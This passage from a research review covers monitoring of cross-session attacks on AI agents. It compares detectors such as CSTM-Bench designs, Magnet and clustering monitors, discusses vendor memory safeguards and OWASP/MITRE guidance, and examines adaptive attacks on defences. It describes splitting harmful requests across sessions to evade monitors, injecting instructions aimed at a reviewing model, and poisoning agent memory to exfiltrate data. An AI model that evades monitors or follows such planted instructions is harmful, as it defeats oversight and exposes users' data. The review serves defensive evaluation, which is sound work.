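In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this kind of splitting helps an attacker. In 1,080 runs, they tried to get nine models to help with two harmful projects, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the project needed. The success rate was 18.7% with the whole project in one message, 26% with it split over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with it split across separate sessions. Splitting made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

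To link sessions, a monitor has to keep some of each session's content, the order of events, and an identifier that shows which sessions belong together, such as a user account, an organisation or the source of a document.

### The CSTM-Bench comparison

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of using retained messages. Its test set, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. Each attack scenario represents a different type of attack, such as slow prompt injection, memory poisoning or data theft in stages. An attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, nearly all in separate sessions, and on average about four of them carry part of the attack. A written policy for each agent defines what counts as a violation. For example, a customer-support assistant must not reveal internal systems.

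Half of the harmless scenarios are routine work. The other half are difficult cases, such as a long series of approvals followed by one more request, that resemble an attack but stay within the policy.

All three designs use Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- **Judge per session:** the model reads each session separately, and one flagged session is enough to flag the scenario.
- **Whole log:** the model reads the user messages from all sessions in order and gives one verdict.
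- **Buffer:** the model reads a selection of up to 50 messages that differ most from the agent's normal work.

To select messages for the buffer, a program first needs a picture of normal work. A language model writes example sentences that comply with the agent's policy, and the program fits a bell-shaped distribution to their embeddings, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then scores each incoming message with embedding x:

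s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ)

The score s increases with the message's distance from the compliant examples, especially in directions where those examples vary little. The threshold τ is set so that 90% of the examples score below it. If τ is 6, a message scoring 5 gets a weight of zero and stays out of the buffer, while one scoring 9 enters with a weight of 3. When the buffer overflows, the program merges similar entries. The model receives the remaining messages in order of weight.

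Azarafrooz ran the test twice, the second time after a language model had reworded the attacks. The harmless scenarios did not change, so both runs produced the same false alarms.

| Design | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, routine | False alarms, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge per session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
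| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The judge caught all of the original attacks from single sessions, so detecting them did not require linking sessions. But it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. The harmless scenarios average about 17 sessions, and each session adds another chance of a false alarm, as each turn does for detectors that score every turn.

After the rewording, the judge flagged no session in 12 of the attacks. These attacks are the real test of linking evidence, and the two cross-session designs did about equally well on them. The whole-log design caught five and the buffer caught six. On the other 14 attacks, where at least one session still looked suspicious on its own, the whole-log design caught eight and the buffer caught 13. The buffer's lead therefore came almost entirely from keeping a suspicious session visible among harmless ones,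 rather than from connecting sessions that each looked innocent. Five attacks escaped all three designs.

### Losing the signal in a log that fits

Azarafrooz calls the main weakness of the whole-log design dilution, meaning that the model overlooks signs of an attack among routine messages. The model missed three of the original attacks and six of the reworded ones in which the judge had flagged at least one session. (The paper's text gives the first number as zero, but its table shows three.) A larger context window would not have prevented these misses, because the logs filled at most 14.8% of the model's one-million-token window (5.1% on average) and the model received every message in full.

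Dilution is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because Azarafrooz did not vary the amount of harmless traffic around an attack. The whole-log design also raised fewer false alarms than the judge (seven versus 12), so some of the nine misses may have occurred because it raised alarms less readily in general.

Isak and Dressman varied the amount of harmless traffic, and the accuracy of their three detectors barely changed. One detector judges each session separately, one keeps a buffer of 20 messages, and one keeps a list of what the user has obtained, so none of them reads a whole log. The result suggests that selecting evidence before the final judgement protects against dilution, but it does not show how much accuracy a detector that reads the whole log would lose. In their introduction, they say that harmless sessions weaken the buffer, but their experiment does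 not support this.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that a monitor that read only a user's most recent requests worked when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when harmless requests pushed the earlier evidence out of its window. They replaced the window with a buffer of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guard model trained on similar attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in many harmless requests still increased the false positive rate of every classifier they tried.

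### How much the buffer result shows

CSTM-Bench is small, and Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as directional. The two designs disagreed on eight of the reworded attacks, of which the buffer caught seven and the whole-log design caught one. If the designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. On difficult cases, their false alarms differed by four scenarios.

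Besides changing the amount of text, the buffer design also presents messages in order of weight and uses a different system prompt, and either difference could explain part of its lead. All the judgements come from Claude models with first-draft prompts, and results might differ with another model family.

The buffer's 50-message limit probably had no effect. No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, and the harmless ones average about 19, so the buffer had room for everything. The threshold τ kept messages out. Azarafrooz attributes the lower false alarm rate partly to merging similar entries, but merging happens only when the buffer overflows. The experiment therefore did not test the hardest part of running such a buffer, which is deciding what to discard from months of history.

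It also does not show that the buffer would have stopped an attack in time, because the model gave one verdict per scenario from the buffer's final contents, without regard to when the messages arrived. The paper's measure of detection before the harmful step therefore shows only whether the model recognised the attack at all.

Azarafrooz designed both the benchmark and the buffer, and works at Intrinsec AI, a company in this field. The paper mentions testing a commercial message selector but doesn't report the results. The two sets of scenarios are public, so other researchers can check the comparison with their own models.

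The most important limit is that the rewording targeted the judge that reads one session at a time and affected the other designs only incidentally. The buffer's lead is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets it. Isak and Dressman simulated such an attacker against the 20-message version of their buffer, using 100 attacks. Recall was 59% at the start, varied between 64% and 71% at moderate intensities, and fell to 43% at the highest. The list-based detector's recall fell from 73% to 66%. These figures are noisy, but they show that a buffer can lose the evidence it was meant to keep.

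### Tracking what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's list-based detector, Magnet, does not need to decide which messages to keep. Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and records which components they contain, as a row of ones and zeros. Magnet then combines the rows from all of a user's sessions:

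V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so a component counts as obtained if any session produced it, and obtaining it again does not change the total. Suppose an attack needs five components and the alarm threshold is 60% of them. A user who obtains one component in January, another in March and a third in June triggers the alarm in June, no matter how many harmless sessions come between.

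The researchers compared the three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless material came from WildChat and from failed attack attempts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge per session | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Buffer of 20 messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

Both ways of carrying evidence forward clearly beat the judge, but Magnet's lead over the buffer is small. Its high precision also depends on the share of attacks among the scenarios. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's figures imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, its precision would be about 2% if one user in a thousand were an attacker.

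Magnet detects only attacks whose components someone has listed, and the test covered two such attacks. It is also better suited to detecting users who are collecting something harmful than to detecting injection attacks on users, because an agent that follows a planted instruction and forwards a confidential file may never produce a listed component.

### Comparing sessions from different accounts

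Magnet and the per-user buffer assume that each attacker uses only one account. The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues instead groups requests by similarity, regardless of who sent them.

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then compares the request's embedding with the centre of each existing group and adds the request to the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. This takes much less computation than comparing the request with every earlier transcript. If the request is highly suspicious, or the largest scores in its group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious entries. For example, three requests from different accounts might score 0.4, 0.35 and 0.45. No single score would justify blocking a user, but their sum of 1.2 exceeds a group threshold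 of 1.0 and triggers a review.

The researchers tested this on cyberattack exercises that an automated attacker had divided among several accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, depending on its settings. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. That rate means interrupting 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Linking accounts helped in both cases, but less than one might expect.

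About 99% of requests had almost no added delay, because the language model rarely reviewed groups. All the attacks came from hostile users. An injection hidden in a document might leave similar traces in the sessions of everyone who opened it, which would suit this method, but the experiments did not test that case.

### Injecting the monitor through its log

A model that reviews combined logs also reads whatever attackers put in them. Azarafrooz describes attacks in which each message looks harmless to the agent, but the messages together form an instruction to the reviewing model. In some CSTM-Bench scenarios, the final session contains text meant to persuade the reviewing model to withdraw its alert. The benchmark counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack, because the model cannot verify that session's claims from the log alone.

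Azarafrooz considers the whole-log design vulnerable to injected messages addressed to the reviewer, but not the buffer design. The claim about the buffer seems too confident. The buffer can break up an instruction that depends on several messages, but it passes the messages it keeps to the model unchanged. A message addressed to a reviewer is unlikely to resemble an agent's normal work, so the buffer may well keep it. The model would then read it again at every check, and the attacker would have created persistent malicious state inside the monitor. The headline results do not show how often these injections changed a verdict.

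Brown and colleagues provide more direct evidence from tests of their 2026 monitor. For two months, six people attacked successive versions of it with access to its scores and groupings. In 644 sessions, they tried to inject instructions into the language model that compares conversations. The monitor caught 528 of these attempts (82%), a respectable result against well-informed attackers, but missed the other 116.

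A monitor's reviewing model is less exposed to injection if it reads less attacker-written text. Magnet's model, for example, reads only the assistant's outputs, though these can repeat text from a malicious document. A monitor could also deny its reviewing model access to tools and memory, so that a successful injection could change a verdict but not start a new action.

### What retention costs

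Storing the text takes little space, since each set of CSTM-Bench scenarios is about ten million characters, or roughly ten megabytes of plain text. Rereading it is more demanding. A provider can save computation if the start of a prompt has not changed since the last check, but the buffer reorders its entries as new messages arrive. On average, only 44% of its entries kept an unchanged position from the start of the list between checks.

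The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that, since June 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. The change affects organisations that previously had zero data retention, meaning that the provider kept no customer content after answering a request. Anthropic justifies the rule on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

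Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Some have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in which the logs stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any alerts to the customer's staff. This limits who can read the logs, but a searchable record of employees' conversations still exists, and the customer has to protect it and pay to store it.

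OpenAI has proposed a monitoring system that would retain less data. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, and previews Private Safety Processing, which works across interactions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, the system looks for patterns in related interactions while preventing OpenAI's staff from reading the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) adds that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. This would protect privacy better than a readable log, but without the underlying text, an analyst would have little basis for deciding whether an alert is false.

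A fixed retention period also limits what a monitor can link. If a document plants a memory and the agent first acts on it six weeks later, a 30-day log no longer contains the session in which the memory was planted. Magnet's rows of ones and zeros are small enough that an operator could keep them for years. But a user's list only grows, so someone who works in security or chemistry might eventually collect enough components to trigger an alarm through legitimate questions. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but an attacker could then avoid detection by waiting for earlier components to expire.

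Retained evidence is useful only if the monitor attributes it correctly. An account does not always correspond to one person, since colleagues may share a login and a company may send all its customers' requests through one account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that grouping requests by account can divide one attacker's activity, while pooling everyone's requests can make unrelated users look like a single attacker. Stronger identity checks would reduce both errors but make the service harder to use and require people to give up more personal information.

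Linking sessions by user account may not work for injected content, because one malicious document can reach many honest users, each of whom has only one suspicious session. To connect those sessions, a monitor would have to group them by the document's source, which requires provenance records that most agents do not keep.

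## Monitoring in deployed products

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks that researchers built for testing. There is less evidence from products in everyday use. Microsoft has counted real attempts to poison assistants' memory, and security researchers have demonstrated attacks on several commercial products. Vendors describe some of their monitors but rarely publish how well they work.

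### Companies planting recommendations

Microsoft (2026) published the best field evidence in February. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts written to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or favour its products. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

Many assistants accept links that open a new chat with a prompt already filled in. Some companies have put such links behind buttons that offer to summarise a web page. A user who clicks gets the summary, but the assistant may also save the company's claim about itself. These companies were all real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Several prompts concerned health or finance, where a slanted recommendation could do serious harm. Free tools generate the links, and their makers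 advertise the tools as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

Microsoft counted prompts, not clicks or altered memories, so its figures show that companies are trying this, but not that any assistant gave worse advice as a result. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. Its example of an executive who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

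They also don't show how common the practice is, because Microsoft doesn't give the number of links it reviewed, and its email search would have missed any button whose link nobody had emailed. Microsoft reports that every prompt contained an instruction meant to have a lasting effect, but that is largely because it set out to count such prompts.

Microsoft also published three searches that customers can run on their own records of emails, Teams messages and clicks. Each looks for links to well-known assistants with a pre-filled prompt containing words about memory, trust or citation. The prompt is visible in the link, so an investigator doesn't need the assistant's logs. However, a legitimate button that asks for a summary with citations could also match, and Microsoft gives no false positive rate.

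A match in the click records identifies a user whose assistant may have stored a false memory. Investigators must check that user's saved memories to confirm it. The searches cover at most the last 30 days, while a planted memory can last much longer. They also don't cover instructions hidden in documents or web pages, which Microsoft lists as another route into memory.

### Demonstrations and vendors' fixes

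In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the macOS app then leaked all the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, including those in later chats. TechSpot reports that OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report as a safety issue rather than a security issue, and issued a partial fix after he submitted a working demonstration.

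The fix blocked the route by which data left the app, but Futurism notes that it did not stop untrusted content from planting memories. An outgoing transfer is one of the clearest signs of an attack, and a planted memory that only biases ChatGPT's answers does not produce one.

Others have since reported related problems. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that the security company Radware showed that a malicious file shared with ChatGPT could change its memory. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's guide to memory poisoning, mentions persistent attacks on Google Gemini's memory.

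Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant read a malicious web page, and the automatic summary at the end of the session copied the attacker's instructions into memory. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant completed the booking and sent the details to the attacker, with nothing in either conversation to alert the user.

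Unit 42 demonstrated its attack with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filters, switched off. Amazon responded that its filter for prompt attacks provides effective protection, and Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but neither gives a detection rate. In the tests of write-time checks described earlier, filters caught direct commands much more often than plausible false statements, so blocking this one attack is weak evidence that the filters would stop other memory attacks.

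Bedrock can record every prompt and response, and a separate trace shows the agent's reasoning, tool calls and use of memory. An investigator could use these records to connect the web page to the later leak if the operator had kept them. Developers can let agents retain memories for up to 365 days, so operators would have to keep the records for as long.

A case involving Anthropic's Claude Code shows that malicious state can persist in an agent's configuration as well as in its memory entries. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how Cisco researchers started with an ordinary task in which the agent suggested installing missing software packages and the user approved. Malicious content then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically. It could influence later sessions in other projects, even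 after a reboot.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which reduced their authority over the model. The article, written by a Cisco employee, calls this the right fix for the route the team found. A monitor that inspected only memory entries would have missed the changes to the hooks.

### Copilot's memory checks and audit log

In June, Microsoft (2026) described how it monitors memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Classifiers inspect content for prompt injection and remove malicious content before Copilot stores it. A second check, called Task Adherence, runs on every explicit memory write and compares the proposed action with the user's request. Microsoft based the account partly on cases reported by Rehberger and two other researchers, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror.

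Task Adherence is a suitable check for injections because a memory the user never asked Copilot to store is illegitimate, however innocent the document's wording. But Microsoft describes this check only for explicit writes, and it acknowledges that memory operations usually happen separately from the user's interactions.

Copilot also adds an event to the organisation's audit log whenever a memory changes. Security staff can search these events and combine them with other alerts in Microsoft Defender and Sentinel. Microsoft eventually wants to trace each memory from the content Copilot read to the later answers the memory influenced, but the event it describes as available today records only the update. Leong's experiments showed that an investigator also needs to know when an agent retrieved an entry and what the entry contained.

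In separate guidance, Microsoft also recommends that operators log every creation, reading, update and deletion of a memory, with the identity responsible, the time and the source. It recommends checking memories again on retrieval and combining the records in Sentinel to look for attacks that span sessions. Microsoft warns that the retrieval check adds delay, and that operators have to weigh how much they log and how long they keep it against users' privacy.

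### OpenAI's guardrails library

OpenAI publishes test results for the monitors in its guardrails library, a set of checks that developers can add to their applications. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes an LLM judge that checks each tool call before it runs and then checks the result. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to transfer money, the judge should block the transfer. It should allow reasonable actions that serve the user's goal, even if they aren't the best choice.

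The library originally evaluated one action at a time. A code change, OpenAI's *Making evals multi-turn. Updating PI sys prompt*, widened the check to tool calls and their results, along with the conversation history. By default, the judge now infers what the user wants from up to ten user messages, according to OpenAI's *Adding multi-turn support to all LLM based guardrails*. This helps when a legitimate action depends on an earlier request, but the judge would miss a permission given before those messages.

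OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a companion check for users who escalate gradually over as many as ten turns. The table shows some current results for both checks. All the models tested are older than OpenAI's current ones.

| Check and judge | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.987 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| Prompt injection, GPT-5 | 0.993 | 58.5% | 4.0 s |
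| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| Jailbreak, GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |

The zero for prompt injection looks worse than it is because the test set contains 1,486 attacks but only 97 harmless cases, so one false alarm pushes the false positive rate above 1%. The column therefore shows how many attacks a judge caught with no false alarms. The published precision figures imply that the default judge could catch at least 95% of the attacks with two false alarms, a false positive rate of 2.1%.

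With two false alarms in 97 cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7%. OpenAI's 99.9% precision at this threshold depends on a test set in which 94% of the cases are attacks. If one case in a thousand were an attack, precision would fall to about 4%.

The zero for jailbreaks reflects a real weakness. OpenAI tested that check on 4,000 conversations, half of them harmless, so a 1% false positive rate allowed 20 false alarms. The default judge raised more than 20 even at its strictest threshold. It could catch 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging about 3% of the harmless conversations, but to catch 95% it had to flag nearly every conversation.

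GPT-4.1's near-perfect result in the table may overstate how well it detects attacks. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 itself to write the harmless conversations, by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, while the attacks came from three other collections. The judge may therefore have separated the two by its own writing style or some other difference between the sources. One collection supplied about three quarters of the attacks in the pool that OpenAI sampled. A test with real harmless conversations would be more informative.

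A detector's measured recall can depend heavily on the test data. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reported 98.6% recall at a 1% false positive rate for the default judge, on 1,000 synthetic agent runs. After OpenAI added runs from AgentDojo, recall at that false positive rate fell to zero. The same code change altered the judge's instructions and the actions it checked, so the new data may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who had read only the earlier edition would have been far too confident in the default judge.

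Some other products have checked even less of the conversation. The bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, filed for the open-source website software Drupal, describes two filters that received the full chat history but examined only the final message.

### What OWASP and MITRE ask operators to record

Two public catalogues now list memory poisoning as a distinct risk. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, consulted more than 100 experts for its December 2025 list of the ten main risks for AI agents, which includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). PointGuard AI summarises the recommended defences as checking entries before storage, separating different users' memories, scoring provenance, letting unverified entries expire and having a person review high-risk retrievals.

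For each memory write, OWASP's *Input threats* suggests logging the source, the agent or session responsible, the time, the store, and either a summary of the content or a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that an entry has changed without keeping a second copy of private information. But a hash can't show what the entry contained if someone has deleted the original, so a log of hashes alone would be poor evidence of poisoning.

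OWASP's reference tool for this entry, Agent Memory Guard, uses hashes to detect changes to memories that should never change. Help Net Security reports that, besides the content checks described earlier, the tool looks for entries of unusual size and changes to protected fields. It then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the entry according to the operator's policy, and logs each decision. Unlike the content checks, the hash comparison doesn't depend on wording, but it doesn't work for ordinary memories, because those are supposed to change.

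MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls the matching technique AI Agent Context Poisoning. The security company Zenity helped add it in 2025. ATLAS divides it into memory poisoning, which lasts across sessions, and thread poisoning, which lasts for the rest of one conversation. If several people share a thread with an agent, a malicious message from one of them can affect how the agent responds to the others.

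ATLAS recommends that operators record the source of every memory update and keep known good versions of the memory, so they can undo suspicious changes. It also recommends auditing security-relevant reads and writes, and watching for unusually frequent updates or an agent repeatedly updating its own memory. Its general logging advice also covers tool use, installation commands and the agent's intermediate steps, which would help with cases like the one in Claude Code. Update frequency seems a weaker signal, because poisoning can succeed with one write and some assistants routinely update memories in the background.

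Neither catalogue supplies tested alarm thresholds. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, is less useful here because its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry repeats the definition but lists no digital objects to monitor. According to AWS guidance, if an operator logs memory events but doesn't connect them to alerts, staff are likely to discover the poisoning only when they review an incident.

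ATLAS rates the technique as "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized", its rating for techniques seen in real incidents. Microsoft had linked its 50 promotional prompts to this entry in February, but the July 2026 edition of ATLAS kept the lower rating. That seems reasonable as long as the public evidence confirms effects only in researchers' own demonstrations and not in the real attempts.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

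Field reports include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Microsoft found prompts by searching for a known pattern, and the product demonstrations became public because researchers disclosed them. A memory that makes an assistant slightly favor one supplier may never give the user a reason to complain. Nobody can calculate recall from these reports because the number of missed attacks is unknown. A low incident count could mean that attacks are rare or that monitors seldom catch them.

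Operators are in a better position to measure false alarms. Analysts who investigate alerts learn what share were genuine, and a company could publish that figure without revealing any customer's conversations. Microsoft has not published it for Copilot's memory checks. Without it, a customer can't estimate how many legitimate memories the checks reject or how much work the alerts will create.

Microsoft's guidance suggests several metrics for tracking progress, but none would fill these gaps. The metrics include the share of memory operations logged with full provenance, the share of known threats covered by a detection rule, and the average time to detect and fix poisoning. An operator could score well on all three while missing most attacks, because a rule can cover a threat without catching it reliably and the average time leaves out incidents that nobody detects.

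An operator could measure recall directly by planting harmless test attacks in a live system, at least for the kinds of attack it plants. ATLAS recommends repeating such exercises under agreed rules and turning each confirmed failure into a new test or detection rule. Operators also need to remove the test instructions from the agent's memory afterwards.

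## Detection when attackers adapt

An attacker whose first attempt fails can change the attack and try again. Most of the detection rates given so far were measured against attackers who do not adapt to the detector, and these rates can fall sharply when attackers do.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs a defence on a set of attacks chosen in advance. An adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack in response to the defence. Let A be the fixed set, and let B be all the attacks that someone could find within a given budget. The two tests then estimate different things:

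fixed test = average over A of P(attack succeeds undetected)

adaptive test = maximum over B of P(attack succeeds undetected)

An adaptive test can't search all of B, so the success rate it finds is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that experiments can't prove a defence robust and can only show that serious attempts to break it failed.

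Results can depend heavily on which attack the tester uses. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two attacks on assistants with no added defence, using 500 conversation-related goals. GPT-5.5 stored the attacker's memory in 4.2% of cases with a method from earlier research, and in 99.8% with their own optimised attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 0% and 64.2%. A company that tested only the older method would have concluded that neither model needed much protection.

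Fresh test data helps, but it doesn't make a test adaptive. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) cites earlier evidence that classifiers score too well when their training and test data come from the same source. It runs fifteen detectors on the output of agents' tools, which is closer to what a deployed detector would read, but the attacks aren't adapted to the detectors.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates "defense-adaptive" attacks, which take a particular defence into account, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, which improve from one attempt to the next. An attack can have either property without the other, since an automated search may run for hundreds of rounds without taking the detector into account, and an expert who knows the detector may try only once. The term "adaptive attacks" could therefore refer to either kind when a paper gives no further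 detail.

### What a sound test reports

Readers can interpret the results of an adaptive test only if they know what the attacker knew, what feedback the attacker received, how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as success.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of attacker access to the model: everything inside it, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the final output. They also assume, as is usual in security, that the attacker knows how the defence works. That assumption is realistic for Corll's detector, because its pattern library is open source. Corll acknowledges that attackers can evade the detector by rephrasing.

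Feedback to an attacker can range from a numerical risk score to no response. A score is especially useful because it shows whether a change helped. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend that explanations shown after an intervention leave out thresholds and signal definitions. But this secrecy offers limited protection. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants, who broke every defence even with limited information and feedback.

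The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If a detector catches a share r of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k gets through is

1 − rᵏ

If a detector has 90% recall and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 41% chance of evading it at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance is higher for an attacker who learns from failures and lower for one who keeps repeating a mistake.

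Researchers also have to define a successful attack before testing starts, as *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does for agents that browse the web. Otherwise, they may count an attack as successful when it evaded the detector only because the attacker's changes made it harmless. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model's response materially follows the injected behaviour, so quoting or translating the malicious text doesn't count. Automatic graders can make mistakes, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

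Finally, evaluators should state which component the attack was adapted to. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* evaluates detectors that use a model's internal signals. Its attack set replaces some failed attacks (53 for one model and 234 for another) with strengthened versions that worked. The attacker saw only the model's behavior, not the detectors' scores, so the strengthened attacks may be no harder to detect even though they are harder for the model to resist.

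*BASIS* (2026) proposes a probe on a model's attention (how strongly the model draws on each part of the text) and uses a more demanding test, with adaptive attacks designed to control the model and lower the probe's score at the same time. The attacker's goal is easy to measure but artificial, since the model only has to print one of 98 fixed phrases. An attack that must make an agent send a file has more to accomplish, so these results may not carry over.

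### Memory defences before and after adaptation

Pulipaka and colleagues' study shows how much adaptation can change a result. They tested six models that save memories by calling a tool, using 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. Of these goals, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs and conversation, and 200 concerned an agent's actions. With no added defence, the optimised attack planted its memory in 64.2% to 99.8% of the conversational cases, depending on the model, and in 6.5% to 97.0% of the agent-action cases.

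They then tried four defences that change the prompt. The first adds a short warning about external content. The second uses a longer warning instead, which a program called GEPA refined by studying where earlier versions had failed. The third, spotlighting, marks the document as untrusted, and the fourth combines spotlighting with the short warning. All four try to stop the model from saving the memory, and none raises an alarm, so these results measure prevention rather than recall.

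To adapt the attack, the researchers repeated their automated search with the defence switched on. The attacker therefore knew the defence and got feedback on failures, but only from a stand-in model. The researchers then applied the finished attack to the six models without tuning it to each one. The table shows the share of conversational goals that each model stored, with and without the GEPA prompt. It omits DeepSeek V4 Pro because the paper gives two different figures for its result under the adapted attack.

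| Model | No defence | GEPA prompt, original attack | GEPA prompt, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |

The GEPA prompt appears to block nearly all attacks on every model in the table when it is tested only against the original attack. After the attack is adapted, the prompt fails on Kimi-K2.6 in almost two thirds of cases. On the agent-action goals, its failure rate on Kimi-K2.6 rises from 2.5% to 37.5%.

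The prompt's development shows how a fixed test can create false confidence. The first version handled about 22 of 24 validation cases correctly, but only 6 of 24 after the researchers introduced a stronger attack. Further optimisation produced the final version, which handled all 24 correctly. The adapted attack then exposed the final prompt's weakness on Kimi-K2.6, even though GEPA had used that model's predecessor, Kimi-K2.5, as one of its two training targets.

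This particular attack had no successes in 500 cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its true success rate on them is probably below about 0.6%. The result is weaker evidence that they would resist a determined attacker, because the search did not optimize the attack against either model.

The adapted attack was also far from the strongest possible. Across the four defences, six models and two kinds of goal, it did worse than the original in 16 of 48 comparisons. With the short warning, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 21.0% of the original attacks and 6.6% of the adapted ones. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate.

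Even that figure can be too low. With spotlighting, Kimi-K2.6 stored 3.2% of the adapted conversational attacks in the main test. In a smaller test on 100 sampled documents, the researchers varied only where the malicious text appeared in the document, and the rate ranged from 3% to 61%. Testing only one position could therefore have made spotlighting look almost perfect.

The results also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer attacks when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. They tested the defences only on models that save their own memories, so the table doesn't cover products in which a separate program saves them. The researchers also tried attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the four defences. Each stored the planted memory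 in 24 of 25 cases. The zero for Claude therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and memory tool, and is little evidence about the product people use.

With the GEPA prompt, assistants across the six models still called the memory tool for at least 69 of 70 direct user requests to remember something. None of those requests came with a document, so the test doesn't show how the prompt affects users who want to save something they have just read.

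### The study's detectors faced easier attacks

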